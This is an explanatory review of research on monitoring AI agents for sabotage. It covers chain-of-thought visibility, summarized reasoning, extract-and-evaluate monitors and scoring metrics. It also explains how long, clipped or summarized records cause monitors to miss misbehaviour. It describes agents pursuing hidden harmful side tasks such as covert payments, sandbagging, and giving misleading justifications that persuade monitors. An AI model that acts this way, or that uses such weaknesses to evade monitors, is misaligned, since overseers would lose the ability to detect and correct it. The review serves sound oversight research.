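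The same counting run can be easy to judge from the raw reasoning, because the agent may write out the count and mention its second task. Agents in SHUSHCAST often discussed the side task directly. METR made no special effort to get them to conceal their reasoning, so the 80% catch rate is for agents that were mostly careless about what they wrote.

A side task that takes more thought should leave more evidence in the chain of thought. In METR's *Early results on monitorability in QA settings* (2025), agents evaded monitors less often when the side task was harder. METR judged difficulty by how much text the model needed to solve the task and how often it succeeded in five attempts. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), Yong, Arnav and colleagues found a similar pattern with a monitor that read the main task and the raw chain of thought,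 but no actions. They used an expanded set of 44 SHUSHCAST side tasks and added physics problems, which they sorted by whether a model could ever answer them without written reasoning. They then compared an open model, gpt-oss-20b, with a version they had trained to control the style of its reasoning. The trained version's g-mean² was 0.16 lower than the original's on problems it could sometimes answer without written reasoning, but only 0.07 lower on problems that needed written reasoning.

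Most of SHUSHCAST's original side tasks need very little reasoning, so the monitor depends on the agent's habit of writing things out. The Jane Street puzzle does need sustained work, but agents may do some of it in code, where an action-only monitor can see it. In one run, an agent in the middle of the machine-learning exercise wrote a program to calculate the puzzle's expected number of ornaments. The GPT-4o monitor read the transcript and gave a probability of zero.

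GPT-4o's mistake was a different kind of miss, in which the monitor failed to use evidence that was in the actions. In another run, GPT-4o noticed the program that searches for weaknesses but decided that it could be part of extracting the secret. GPT-5 made such mistakes too. One agent wrote the required phrase to its notes, searched the file to confirm it was there, and then added it again. METR thinks a person would have found this suspicious. GPT-5, without access to the reasoning, gave the run 0.03 and didn't mention the checking. Raw reasoning can help with these misses too, as it did in OpenAI's March 2025 study.

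### Why Claude's summaries may have helped less

METR suggests that Claude's reasoning made less difference because it was summarized. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) makes this plausible. It found that Claude's hidden reasoning on a set of programming problems was about five times as long as the summaries shown to users. It also found a summary of a mathematics solution that covered only the formatting of the answer.

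The difference in length doesn't show what information a monitor loses. A summary a fifth as long as the original could keep or omit the one sentence that matters, as in the billing example. METR doesn't report how often Claude's summaries mentioned the side task. Counting those mentions would be an easy first check.

METR also points out that monitors caught Claude very often without its reasoning, which left less room for improvement. The corrected figures allow a rough test of this explanation. Without reasoning, monitors missed 48% of GPT-5's runs and 28% of Claude's. The raw text reduced GPT-5's misses to 20%, a fall of 58%. If the summaries had reduced Claude's misses in the same proportion, monitors would have caught about 88% of its runs, but they caught 78%. So a lack of room can't fully explain Claude's smaller gain, unless the Claude runs that monitors missed were also harder to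 catch with reasoning. That is possible, since the easy runs had already been removed from the pool, but the published averages don't show it. The explanation was stronger before July, when Claude's catch rate without reasoning was 80%.

The two agents' figures also come from different selections of runs. METR counted only runs in which the agent completed its side task and the monitor managed to process the transcript, and it warns that the data for GPT-5 and Claude are not directly comparable for this reason. The mix of side tasks alone could produce a sizeable gap. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of runs with the program that searches for weaknesses and 40% of runs with a counting exercise. If an agent's successful runs are split evenly between the two, the monitor catches 65% of them. If three-quarters involve the program, perhaps because the agent failed the counting more often, the monitor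 catches 77.5%, even though neither the monitor nor the reasoning is any better.

Selection also affects the comparison within each agent. METR could show reasoning only for main tasks that were already public, because it couldn't access the reasoning under an arrangement in which the provider stores no data. The agents with visible reasoning therefore had fewer runs on fewer main tasks, which may explain some of the rise from 52% to 80%. The monitors may have changed too, because METR used only OpenAI's models to read GPT-5's raw reasoning, at OpenAI's request.

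Reasoning also makes transcripts longer, and some no longer fit in the weaker monitors' context windows. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't process 23% of all its runs and DeepSeek R1 couldn't process 8.7%, mostly runs with visible reasoning. METR left these runs out of the averages in the table. It suspects that shorter runs are easier to monitor. If so, leaving out the long ones would make visible reasoning look more helpful than it was. When METR kept only runs that every monitor could process, every monitor caught agents more easily when their reasoning was visible, but the comparison still used different runs for visible and hidden reasoning.

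The direction of the GPT-5 result is still credible because it agrees with OpenAI's larger comparison and with what the transcripts contain. The contrast with Claude is much weaker evidence because the agent and the form of its reasoning changed together, and the table has no result for GPT-5 with summaries or for Claude with raw text. Running more SHUSHCAST tasks in the same way would make the four numbers more precise but wouldn't fill either gap.

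### Giving one monitor the same runs twice

A direct test would have one model summarize another agent's raw reasoning. The same monitor would then judge each run with the raw text and, in a fresh session, with the summary. A third reading with no reasoning would show how much the reasoning helped the monitor. The researchers would have to set the 5% threshold separately for each view, on the same innocent runs, because extra text can change the scores of innocent runs too.

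Giving the monitor summaries of GPT-5's reasoning would fill one of the gaps in the table. If the catch rate with summaries were close to the rate with raw text, the summaries would have kept most of what the monitor needed, and Claude's smaller gain would probably have come from Claude's behaviour or the selection of runs. If it were close to the rate with no reasoning, that would be strong evidence that summarizing can remove the advantage of seeing the reasoning. Either result would apply only to the summarizing model that the researchers used. To learn what Anthropic's summaries lose, they would need both Claude's raw reasoning and the summaries Anthropic produces from it.

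Having the monitor read both versions of the same runs also shows which evidence the summaries leave out. Suppose it catches 80 of 100 bad runs with the raw text and 70 with the summaries. With the summaries, it may have missed ten of the original 80 and caught no new ones, or missed 18 and caught eight new ones because the shorter text made the important sentence easier to find. The total is 70 either way, but a developer could read the 18 missed runs to find out what the summaries omitted. Some verdicts will also change by chance, so the monitor should read each version more than once.

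*A False Average* (2026) comes close to this design. It sets each agent's threshold at roughly 5% false alarms, as METR does, and has one monitor score the same actions with the agent's visible commentary, with its hidden reasoning, and with all reasoning removed. However, the hidden reasoning is summarized for GPT-5.4 and raw for the other agents, so the form of the reasoning still varies by agent. The comparison also covers only a handful of runs. The paper treats the thinking it got from Claude Opus as raw, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* says Claude's interface returns only a summary, so some of the supposedly raw text may have been summarized too.

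A test of summaries also needs bad runs whose actions look ordinary, which SHUSHCAST's counting exercises would provide. In a separate count in *A False Average*, the monitor flagged 126 of 127 unaided cheating runs from their actions alone, so reasoning of any kind could have helped it catch at most one more.

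## Sabotage tests in which monitors did better with less to read

In OpenAI's and METR's tests, monitors usually caught more misbehaviour when they could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. In Arike and colleagues' *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (2026), however, monitors often did better with part of the record than with all of it. The paper calls this the less-is-more effect. It also appeared in a British government test in 2026, where monitors missed more misbehaviour when they were given the agent's reasoning as well. An ideal monitor could ignore whatever didn't help it, so the effect must come from how current models read.

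### Three places to commit sabotage

Arike and colleagues used three test environments. In each, the side task is harmful and the monitor doesn't see the instruction that assigned it.

- In SHADE-Arena, the agent does office work with email, calendars, bank accounts and similar tools while pursuing a harmful goal related to that work.
- In BigCodeBench-Sabotage, it solves a programming problem and puts something harmful into the code.
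- In MLE-Sabotage, it builds a machine-learning model and deliberately damages the result.

*SHADE-Arena*, by Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, describes 17 pairs of main and side tasks. In one pair, the main task is to work out from a user's emails how much she owes each friend and pay them, and the side task is to send $5,000 to an outsider. In another, the agent books flights for visitors to a conference, and the side task is to book only with American Airlines even though its fares are far higher. A typical environment has at least 20 tools, and a successful attempt at the main task takes about 25 turns.

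The monitors in that study read the user's request, the agent's messages and the tool outputs, but not the system prompt or the private scratchpad in which the agent planned. The best monitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.87. At a threshold that caught 80% of the sabotage, it would also have flagged more than 20% of the innocent runs. Human reviewers did worse, reaching an AUROC of 0.65 on a sample of 32 transcripts after spending an average of 103 minutes on each.

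Kutasov and colleagues also removed the scratchpad, so the agent had nowhere private to think. The three best saboteurs then succeeded much less often, partly because they openly mentioned the side task and partly because they made small mistakes, such as miscopying a password-like key. Removing the scratchpad changes the runs themselves, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring the chain of thought, though it is sometimes read as evidence for such monitoring. Arike and colleagues kept the runs the same and changed only what the monitor saw.

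### The four monitors

Three of the four monitors are familiar: one reads the actions, one reads the reasoning, and one reads both. But Arike and colleagues count only tool calls as actions. They count everything else the agent writes as reasoning, including its remarks between tool calls and its final report to the user. Guan and colleagues' action-only monitor saw more than tool calls, so a poor result for "action-only" monitoring in one paper is weak evidence about the action-only monitor in the other. The broad definition of reasoning also gives a reasoning-only monitor something to read when the agent isn't a reasoning model.

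The fourth monitor, extract-and-evaluate, splits the job between two models:

1. The first model reads the trajectory and copies out the passages that look suspicious, word for word.
2. The second model gets those quotes and the description of the agent's task, and nothing else from the run.
3. The second model gives a suspicion score, which goes against a threshold in the usual way.

The first model can err toward quoting too much, because it doesn't decide whether to raise the alarm. The second model makes that decision without reading the long stretches of routine work around the quotes. Copying also avoids the kind of rewording that removed the billing agent's admission. The weakness is that the second model never sees anything the first model fails to quote.

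### Scoring the part of the curve that matters

Ordinary AUROC gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. Nobody would run a monitor that flags 60% of innocent work, so much of that average covers settings of no practical interest. Log-AUROC is a version that puts the false alarm rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives the low rates far more weight. One way to write it is:

log-AUROC = (1 ÷ ln(1/ε)) × ∫ C(*x*) ÷ *x* d*x*, taken from *x* = ε to *x* = 1

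Here C(*x*) is the catch rate at false alarm rate *x*, and ε is the lowest false alarm rate included in the score. If ε is 0.1%, each of the ranges 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100% gets a third of the weight. A perfect monitor then scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.14.

The drawback is that the score is noisy. In a test with 200 innocent runs, the lowest false alarm rate above zero is one in 200, or 0.5%. False alarm rates between 0.1% and 0.5% make up 23% of the score, and that whole portion depends on the single innocent run that looked most suspicious. One odd run can therefore move a monitor up or down the ranking. The score also depends on the choice of ε, and no particular value is obviously right.

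*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* rejected log-AUROC after finding that it varied a lot when the same monitors scored the same runs several times. The paper instead used partial AUROC, which averages the catch rate over false alarm rates from 0 to 20%. This measure is steadier, but it gives the catch rate at 15% false alarms as much weight as the catch rate at 1%, and a team with few human reviewers could only handle a 1% false alarm rate.

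### What filtering gained

Arike and colleagues tested eight pairings of a monitor model with an environment. In seven of them, the monitor did better with at least one filtered version of the record than with the full record.

That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the four monitors read a filtered record. If all four were equally good, one of those three would still come first by chance in about six of eight pairings. The sizes of the differences and which filter won are more informative.

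Action-only monitoring came last in five of the eight pairings and never came first, so the less-is-more effect doesn't justify hiding the agent's reasoning. The agent's own text contained evidence the monitors needed, and leaving it out hurt their performance more than giving them too much of it. Selecting which parts of the record monitors read seems to help.

The largest gains came from extract-and-evaluate. It raised the catch rate for sabotaged runs by 16.8 percentage points on one of the two coding benchmarks, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The gain was 31.5 points when a stronger model did the scoring as the second reader, though some of the increase may come from the stronger model itself.

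### How an agent's openness can mislead

Arike and colleagues propose that the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor by making the side task look legitimate. The agent has received the side task as an instruction, so it writes about the task openly, as a normal part of the job, and gives reasons for each step. The monitor hasn't seen the instruction, so it infers from the agent's calm explanation that the user asked for the task.

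In the task with the $5,000 transfer, the agent might write, to use an invented example, that it will now send "the $5,000 payment, as instructed." The remark would be true, since someone did give that instruction. A monitor that reads it among two dozen legitimate steps may take it as a sign of an earlier request. A second model that sees only the remark, the transfer and the user's request could more easily notice that the request is about debts to friends and mentions no such payment.

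One of the paper's results fits this account well. Reasoning-only monitors caught 61.7% of the subtle cases from the non-reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 20.0% of those from the reasoning version, which gave them more to read. A model that reasons at length may give a fuller justification for what it is about to do, but it may also plan subtler sabotage. The two catch rates aren't enough to separate these explanations.

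The test design might also exaggerate the effect. An agent that misbehaves of its own accord has no hidden instruction to cite, so its justifications might be less convincing. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, provide some evidence that such justifications can still arise. They trained a small Llama model to favour one kind of choice, such as taking a reward now, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite. The trained model increasingly broke the principles while arguing that it was following them, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology, and point out that it can be perfectly faithful, because a bad argument may still be the model's actual reasoning.

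Their monitor was the same small model without the extra training. It judged each answer twice, once with only the principles and the answer, and once with the reasoning added. As the agent's training went on, there were more cases in which the monitor correctly flagged an answer without the reasoning but approved it after reading the reasoning. This count leaves out any cases in which the reasoning helped, so it shows that the reasoning could persuade the monitor to approve a bad answer, but not whether it did more harm than good overall.

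Hiding the chain of thought from a monitor doesn't fully protect it from misleading explanations, because agents also explain their actions in code comments and reports to users. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* never saw the chain of thought, yet they missed cases where agents disclosed a suspicious action and described it as harmless. Kutasov and colleagues likewise saw monitors accept a clearly false story that justified an attack.

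### Extra context can hurt without persuading anyone

Persuasion probably isn't the whole explanation. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, tested monitors on agents that probe computer systems for security weaknesses. Each agent has permission to attack only some systems, and the monitor judges each tool call before it runs to keep the agent within those limits. The test has 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs. Five professional penetration testers labelled every call and, by majority vote, judged 7.7% out of bounds. The agents had no hidden side task, but the researchers designed the work so that the easiest way to do it went out of bounds.

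Eight monitor models judged the calls in five views. The smallest view contained a general policy and the proposed call. The others successively added the user's request, the earlier tool calls, summaries of the tool outputs, and then the full record with complete outputs and the agent's reasoning. Four of the eight models had their highest F1 with just the policy, the request and the proposed call. The two highest-scoring models, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, did best with the full record.

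The table gives four of the models in three of the views. The first figure is the catch rate and the second is precision.

| Monitor | Request and proposed call | Plus earlier tool calls | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79% / 40% | 87% / 50% | 86% / 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% / 39% | 86% / 45% | 84% / 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% / 42% | 43% / 58% | 44% / 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% / 35% | 76% / 28% | 63% / 26% |

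The number of sabotage attempts Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught fell by nearly half once it could see the earlier tool calls. It had not read any of the agent's reasoning, so the agent's arguments could not have persuaded it. My best guess is habituation, if that word applies to a model, with the next command looking like more of the same after thirty acceptable ones.

 

Some of that fall is a trade-off, because Sonnet also raised fewer false alarms with the longer view, about 2.5% of permitted calls against 9%. It had become more lenient overall. GPT-5.4-mini did worse on both counts with the full record, catching fewer violations and raising slightly more false alarms. Even Opus, which had its best F1 with the full record, caught the most violations with the short view, and Caldwell and colleagues recommend that setting where a single miss would be unacceptable. They ran each combination only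 once, so small differences in the table mean little.

In the smallest view, which left out the user's request, seven of the eight models caught almost nothing, because the same command can be a permitted attack on one machine and a forbidden one on another. A monitor can do without much of the history, but it needs a description of what the agent was supposed to do. Extract-and-evaluate gives the second model this description along with the quotes.

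### Why the quotes weren't enough in SHADE-Arena

Extract-and-evaluate didn't help in SHADE-Arena, perhaps because the side tasks there are closely related to the main tasks, so whether an action is harmful often depends on facts elsewhere in the record. A booking with American Airlines is suspicious only to a reader who knows about the cheaper fares. The $5,000 transfer would be fine if one of the emails showed that the user owed the money. A second model that has the quote and the task description, but not the fares or the emails, doesn't have enough information to judge either action.

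The first model could quote those facts too, but it would first have to work out why they matter, which is most of the second model's job. Kutasov and colleagues found that monitors in SHADE-Arena often missed an attack entirely or noticed only one step of several. If the first model has the same trouble, it will pass on an incomplete set of quotes, and the second model cannot detect that anything is missing. The method probably works better on sabotaged code, because a few harmful lines can often be judged against the task description with little other context.

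### Scoring reasoning and actions separately

An earlier hybrid monitor, from *CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav et al., 2025), keeps the whole record but scores the reasoning and the actions independently, then takes a weighted average. Arnav and colleagues tested monitors on agents that solved coding problems while pursuing harmful side tasks. They found that reading the chain of thought helped monitors catch subtle sabotage, but misleading rationalizations in it made them worse at catching obvious sabotage. The hybrid did better than monitoring either the reasoning or the actions alone.

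Suppose the agent's explanation is so reasonable that the reasoning gets a suspicion score of 20 out of 100, while the code alone gets 90. With equal weights, the hybrid score is 55, and a threshold of 50 would flag the run. A monitor that read both together might have scored the same code at 30 because of the explanation.

Averaging can let a convincing explanation offset suspicious code. If the explanation scored 0, the average would be 45 and the run would pass, even though the code scored 90. Taking the higher score would prevent this, but either monitor could then flag an innocent run, so two monitors with a 1% false alarm rate each could together flag up to 2% of innocent runs. The hybrid also can't detect evidence that appears only when the two parts are read together, such as an agent writing that it will leave a file alone and then deleting it.

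The hybrid design keeps the agent's excuses from influencing the score for its actions, but it doesn't shorten the text. Extract-and-evaluate does, but a persuasive passage can still reach the second model if the first one quotes it. A developer could combine the two designs.

### Stronger monitors and longer runs

There is decent evidence that better monitors are harder to fool. When Howe and Carroll replaced their small monitor with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the agent's reasoning misled the new monitor in at most two of about 60 cases, no matter how long the agent had trained. The two best models in *ScopeJudge* made good use of the full record.

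Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found a similar split in a setting without sabotage. Models judged whether answers to factual questions were correct, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. In one test, where 23% of the answers were correct, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of answers without the reasoning and 88% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 19%, and its verdicts became more accurate, although it also rejected more correct answers.

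But Tu and colleagues also found that every judge, strong or weak, accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model than the others whose answers they tested. A monitor's reliability may therefore depend on how capable it is relative to the model whose reasoning it reads. Agents are improving too, and to save money, developers often choose monitors that are smaller than the agents they watch. Howe and Carroll note that the usual remedy, passing doubtful cases to a larger model, fails here because a small monitor that has been persuaded won't mark the case as doubtful.

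SHADE-Arena has become easier for monitors that never read the reasoning. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.977 for the strongest such monitor on 14 of its scenarios. This isn't directly comparable to the 0.87 in the original paper, because they scored individual steps instead of whole runs and used newer agents. Still, it suggests that much of what monitors once missed in SHADE-Arena was visible in the actions.

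A run of 1,000 steps may contain no more sabotage than a run of 25, so a monitor may have to find the same amount of evidence in far more harmless material. Kutasov and colleagues found that GPT-4o did slightly better when it reviewed the conversation after every turn instead of once at the end, though reviewing every turn also led it to rate many more transcripts as highly suspicious. A direct test of length would pad a sabotaged run with harmless steps and measure how each monitor's score changes. Until someone runs that test, it seems most likely that persuasion will become less of a problem wherever the monitor is at least as capable as the agent, while the volume of material will become a bigger problem.

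That would favour designs like extract-and-evaluate, in which the expensive evaluator reads only a page or so. But the extractor still has to read the entire run, and the evaluator cannot catch anything the extractor missed.

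## Monitoring long runs by summarizing or cutting the record

Some records are too long to fit in a monitor's input. *TRAIL* (2025), which tests how well models find errors in agent runs, includes traces about twice as long as several of the tested models can accept. Even a record that fits costs money to read, and models tend to become less reliable as they read more. Hong, Troynikov and Huber of the database company Chroma showed this in *Context Rot* (2025) by changing only the amount of text in simple tasks. Developers therefore often give the monitor a shortened record, and how they shorten it affects which misbehaviour the monitor can catch.

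### Four ways to read a run

Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, compared ways of organizing the reading. They used SHADE-Arena and a new set of tasks, CUA-SHADE-Arena, in which the agent operates a computer. Their monitors read a run in one of four ways:

- The monitor reads the whole run at once.
- It splits the run into chunks, summarizes each one separately, merges the summaries and judges the result.
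- It reads the chunks in order and updates a running summary as it goes.
- It combines chunk summaries with a running summary, a hybrid that Kale and colleagues proposed.

Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 in total and buys three $400 licences, at steps 20, 150 and 300. A monitor that reads the whole run has all three prices but must pick them out of hundreds of steps. Separate chunk summaries might each record "bought a licence, within budget", which is true of each purchase alone. A running summary can keep the total, but only if the summarizer wrote down the first price before anything suggested it would matter. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* describes how chunk summaries can similarly miss a purpose spread over many harmless-looking actions.

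The hybrid consistently outperformed the older arrangements and let weaker models reliably monitor stronger agents. How the monitor read the record mattered more than how much Kale and colleagues told the monitor about the agent.

*Stress Testing* also proposes a monitor that combines an overall judgement of the run with separate scores for its critical passages, and reports that this raised the average AUROC from 0.26 to 0.91. An AUROC of 0.26 is far worse than guessing, which may be partly because the researchers had selected the runs with the lowest suspicion scores.

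Kale and colleagues also had people discuss runs with the monitor, which then gave an updated verdict. This worked best when people looked only at runs the monitor had already flagged. It raised the catch rate by about 15% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

Checking only flagged runs can raise the catch rate, even though reviewers can't add a run that the monitor passed, because they remove false alarms and so allow a lower threshold. For example, with 100 bad runs and 1,000 innocent ones, a strict threshold might flag 50 bad runs and 10 innocent ones, and a looser one 70 and 50. If reviewers then clear 40 of the 50 false alarms and wrongly clear 8 of the bad runs, the catch rate rises from 50% to 62% with the same 10 false alarms. This requires people to read all 120 flagged runs.

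### Reading in chunks without summaries

A monitor can also score each chunk directly, without summaries. The LessWrong post *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception* tried this on 553 transcripts from a METR collection. Of these, 293 were innocent. In the rest the agent was sandbagging, usually because it had been instructed to. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript either whole or in chunks of 20 messages. A chunked transcript got the score of its most suspicious chunk.

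Reading in chunks caught many runs that the same model had missed when it read the whole transcript. It caught about 93% of the missed runs in which the agent deliberately solved only part of the problem, 86% of those in which it imitated a weaker model, and 45% of those in which it refused the work. Reading in chunks raised no false alarms. Every whole transcript fit within GPT-4.1 mini's limit of a million tokens (word fragments), since all were under 150,000.

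The post suggests that chunking helps when the evidence is in a few neighbouring messages, though it didn't measure this. Neither method caught any of the 17 runs in which the agent gave up, or any of the 53 in another category. The test used one monitor model, one chunk size and one threshold.

Taking the highest chunk score can cause more false alarms on longer runs. If each innocent chunk has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, an innocent run of 50 chunks has a 39% chance of at least one. *Control OSWorld* (2026) found that monitors that score every step did worse than whole-run monitors when few false alarms were allowed, because honest runs often looked suspicious in their first few steps.

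### What length does to a monitor

In *Paranoid Monitors* (2026), Yang, Muhamed and colleagues padded runs to separate the effect of length from that of the amount of sabotage. They took innocent runs of SHADE-Arena's bank-transfer task and added harmless email and file searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens. They then made pairs of runs that differed only in a violation, such as a payment to the wrong person. The monitor read the tool calls and outputs but not the agent's private reasoning, and gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

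With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the difference between the average scores of bad and innocent runs shrank to about zero in the longest records. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes scored innocent runs as more suspicious than bad ones. In *ScopeJudge*, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more lenient when it could see more history. A threshold chosen on short runs could therefore produce too many or too few alarms on long ones, depending on the monitor and the task.

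Length doesn't explain all the failures in *Paranoid Monitors*. For two of the four kinds of violation, the monitor was poor at telling bad runs from innocent ones at every length. Another monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused to judge any run under 40,000 tokens for one kind of violation, apparently because it misclassified the request as one for help with money laundering.

Yang and colleagues got better results by having one model read the whole run and write a ledger of relevant facts, and a second model judge only the ledger. In the longest records, this raised the difference in scores above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. However, the first model had a separate prompt for each kind, specifying what sort of fact to look for, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour.

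*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested the effect of such a hint on monitors judging whether an assistant had leaked another customer's data. Where the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, telling the monitors what to check raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Some of the ledger's benefit may therefore have come from its more specific instructions.

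Most other results on length compare runs that happened to be long with runs that happened to be short. In *StepShield* (2026), an AI judge's score for timely detection fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. Twenty steps is too short to strain most models' capacity, so the longer runs were probably harder for some other reason. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) labelled 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Only one error per run was decisive, and agents later repaired about 62% of the rest. Longer runs contained more of these minor errors, which gave a judge more wrong candidates to choose from and may explain the drop in *StepShield*.

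In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs. Accuracy stayed relatively stable for a version of Gemini that reasons before answering, which suggests that some of the loss comes from how carefully a monitor reads.

Shortening the text doesn't guarantee that a monitor will find what matters in it. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 misses by extract-and-evaluate monitors. In 621 of them, the monitor had failed to notice the attack at all.

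### When the evidence is gone

A better monitor may recover evidence that a weaker one overlooked, but no monitor can recover evidence that somebody removed before it started reading. Xu uses a standard result from statistics to put a limit on this:

highest possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad runs caught and the share of innocent runs cleared. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different the records of bad and innocent runs are. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same records equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both. If a cut leaves half of the bad runs unmistakable and the other half looking just like innocent runs, TV is 0.5, and no monitor reading the cut records can exceed 75% balanced accuracy.

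*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how easy it is to overlook this limit. An AI judge saw only the user's request and the agent's final reply, but the faults were in the steps between and did not change the reply. The judge flagged faulty and clean runs at the same rates, between 34% and 76% depending on the type of fault, because what it saw of them was identical. Without the clean runs for comparison, those rates would look like partial success. When the same model checked each step, it caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

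### Losing the beginning or the end

Suppose a user starts a run by asking an agent to free up disk space but keep the audit folder. The agent deletes the folder at step 390 of 400. If the monitor gets only the last 100 steps, it misses the user's instruction, and the deletion looks like part of the cleanup. If it gets only the first 300, it misses the deletion.

Cutting the beginning of the record hides violations of instructions and false claims about earlier work, while cutting the end hides late actions and the final report. The monitor can often detect that something is missing, because the record starts in the middle of a task or stops without an answer, but it can't determine whether the missing part matters. If software has replaced the early steps with a summary, the monitor may not even notice the gap.

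Researchers have measured both losses, though mostly in small tests. *StepShield* varied how many earlier steps its judge could see. The judge caught 58% of bad runs from the current step alone, 62% with five earlier steps and 60% with all of them. Leaving out steps more than five back did not lower the catch rate, but none of those runs had more than 20 steps. The result is therefore little help in judging what a monitor loses when an instruction from step 1 governs an action at step 390.

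*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) instead cut off the end of the chain of thought. Its agents read material in which an outsider had planted instructions, and monitors predicted from the first part of the reasoning whether the agent would obey. On a set of banking tasks, two weak monitors given the first 30% of the reasoning scored 0.50 and 0.53, about the same as guessing, although the paper puts the achievable score at 0.78.

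Stronger monitors came closer to that limit. Across two sets of tasks, two strong monitors both gave low scores in 15 cases where the agent was already bound to obey the planted instruction after 30% of its reasoning. In nine of those cases, the text up to that point hadn't mentioned the instruction.

The end of the reasoning can also help a monitor find earlier mistakes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors missed 42.2% of faulty reasoning when they judged it bit by bit as it grew, and 38.3% when they read the finished text. The difference is modest, and the two methods also differed in ways other than whether the monitor saw the conclusion.

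### Clipping long tool outputs

Suppose an agent runs a large set of tests and tells the user that they all passed, but the last line of the 900-line log shows three failures. A monitor that gets only the first 500 characters of each tool output sees some passing tests and the agent's claim, which seems to match them.

Clipping tool outputs hides misbehaviour that depends on what a tool returned, such as lying about a result, ignoring a warning or copying a password from deep inside a file. The record still includes the tool call, which shows, for example, that the agent ran the tests. The monitor can detect that the output is incomplete only if the software marks the cut.

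*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured this loss in an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the agent read them, even though the longest prompt used less than 6% of the model's capacity. It kept the beginning of each result, so whether information survived depended on its position. In the cut results, one list near the start reached the agent 99.3% of the time, while another further down reached it only 4.7% of the time.

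In a recording from a real system, one result had 33,370 characters, and cutting it to the 6,000-character limit removed all 128 records in the list that held the evidence of the fault. Every cut in the study also broke the data's format, which a careful reader could notice. Sehgal and colleagues found similar cutting by position in two of seven widely used agent frameworks. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other removes the middle of anything over 20,000.

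In their controlled experiment, the agent identified the fault in all 15 runs with clipped outputs, compared with 14 of 15 with complete ones, but it made at least 28% more tool calls to find the answer another way. A monitor that reads a finished record usually can't run the tool again, so the agent's success is poor evidence that a monitor would cope with clipped outputs.

Where the cut happens also affects what the monitor should conclude. If the harness clipped the test log before the agent read it, the agent never saw the three failures and its report was an honest mistake. If only the monitor's copy was clipped, the agent may have lied. To tell these cases apart, the monitor needs both the text the agent received and the complete output.

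Sometimes nobody has kept the complete output. *Harness or Model?* (2026) examined whether a 30,000-byte limit on tool outputs had affected its coding agents. It couldn't establish whether the limit had ever cut anything, because its archive held only the first 2,000 characters of each output.

These studies measure how much text is lost to clipping and how clipping affects an agent. It is reasonable to infer that clipping also lowers a monitor's catch rate, but measuring that effect would require a different experiment, in which one monitor reads the same runs with clipped and complete outputs.

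### When a telling detail becomes a bland phrase

A user asks an agent to pay the rent to an account ending in 4471, and the agent sends the money to one ending in 4417. If the monitor sees only the summary "Paid the rent as requested," it has no account number to compare with the one in the request.

Rewriting hides misbehaviour that depends on an exact value, such as a recipient, an amount or a file name. It can also remove an admission from the agent's reasoning, as in the billing example. This loss is the hardest for a monitor to detect, because the summary still reads as a complete sentence.

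Anthropic has checked the quality of such summaries in its monitoring of how people use Claude to operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system that summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. The system then summarizes those summaries, usually for one user at a time. This can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows, such as a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

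Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. Those figures include summaries with minor deficiencies and are averages over all the interactions in the sample. If 1 in 100 interactions were harmful, the summaries could omit the decisive detail from every one of them and still be 98% complete. The sample included deliberate attempts at misuse, but the published figures don't separate them from ordinary use or show what share of them was caught.

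*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) comes closer to measuring the loss of detail, though not in a monitor. The researchers had a model extract facts from long histories to prepare training data for an AI's long-term memory. The model recorded 25% more names and 59% more numbers per fact when it saw only the current chunk and facts from the previous two than when it saw the full history. A summary of a whole run may therefore be less specific than summaries of its parts.

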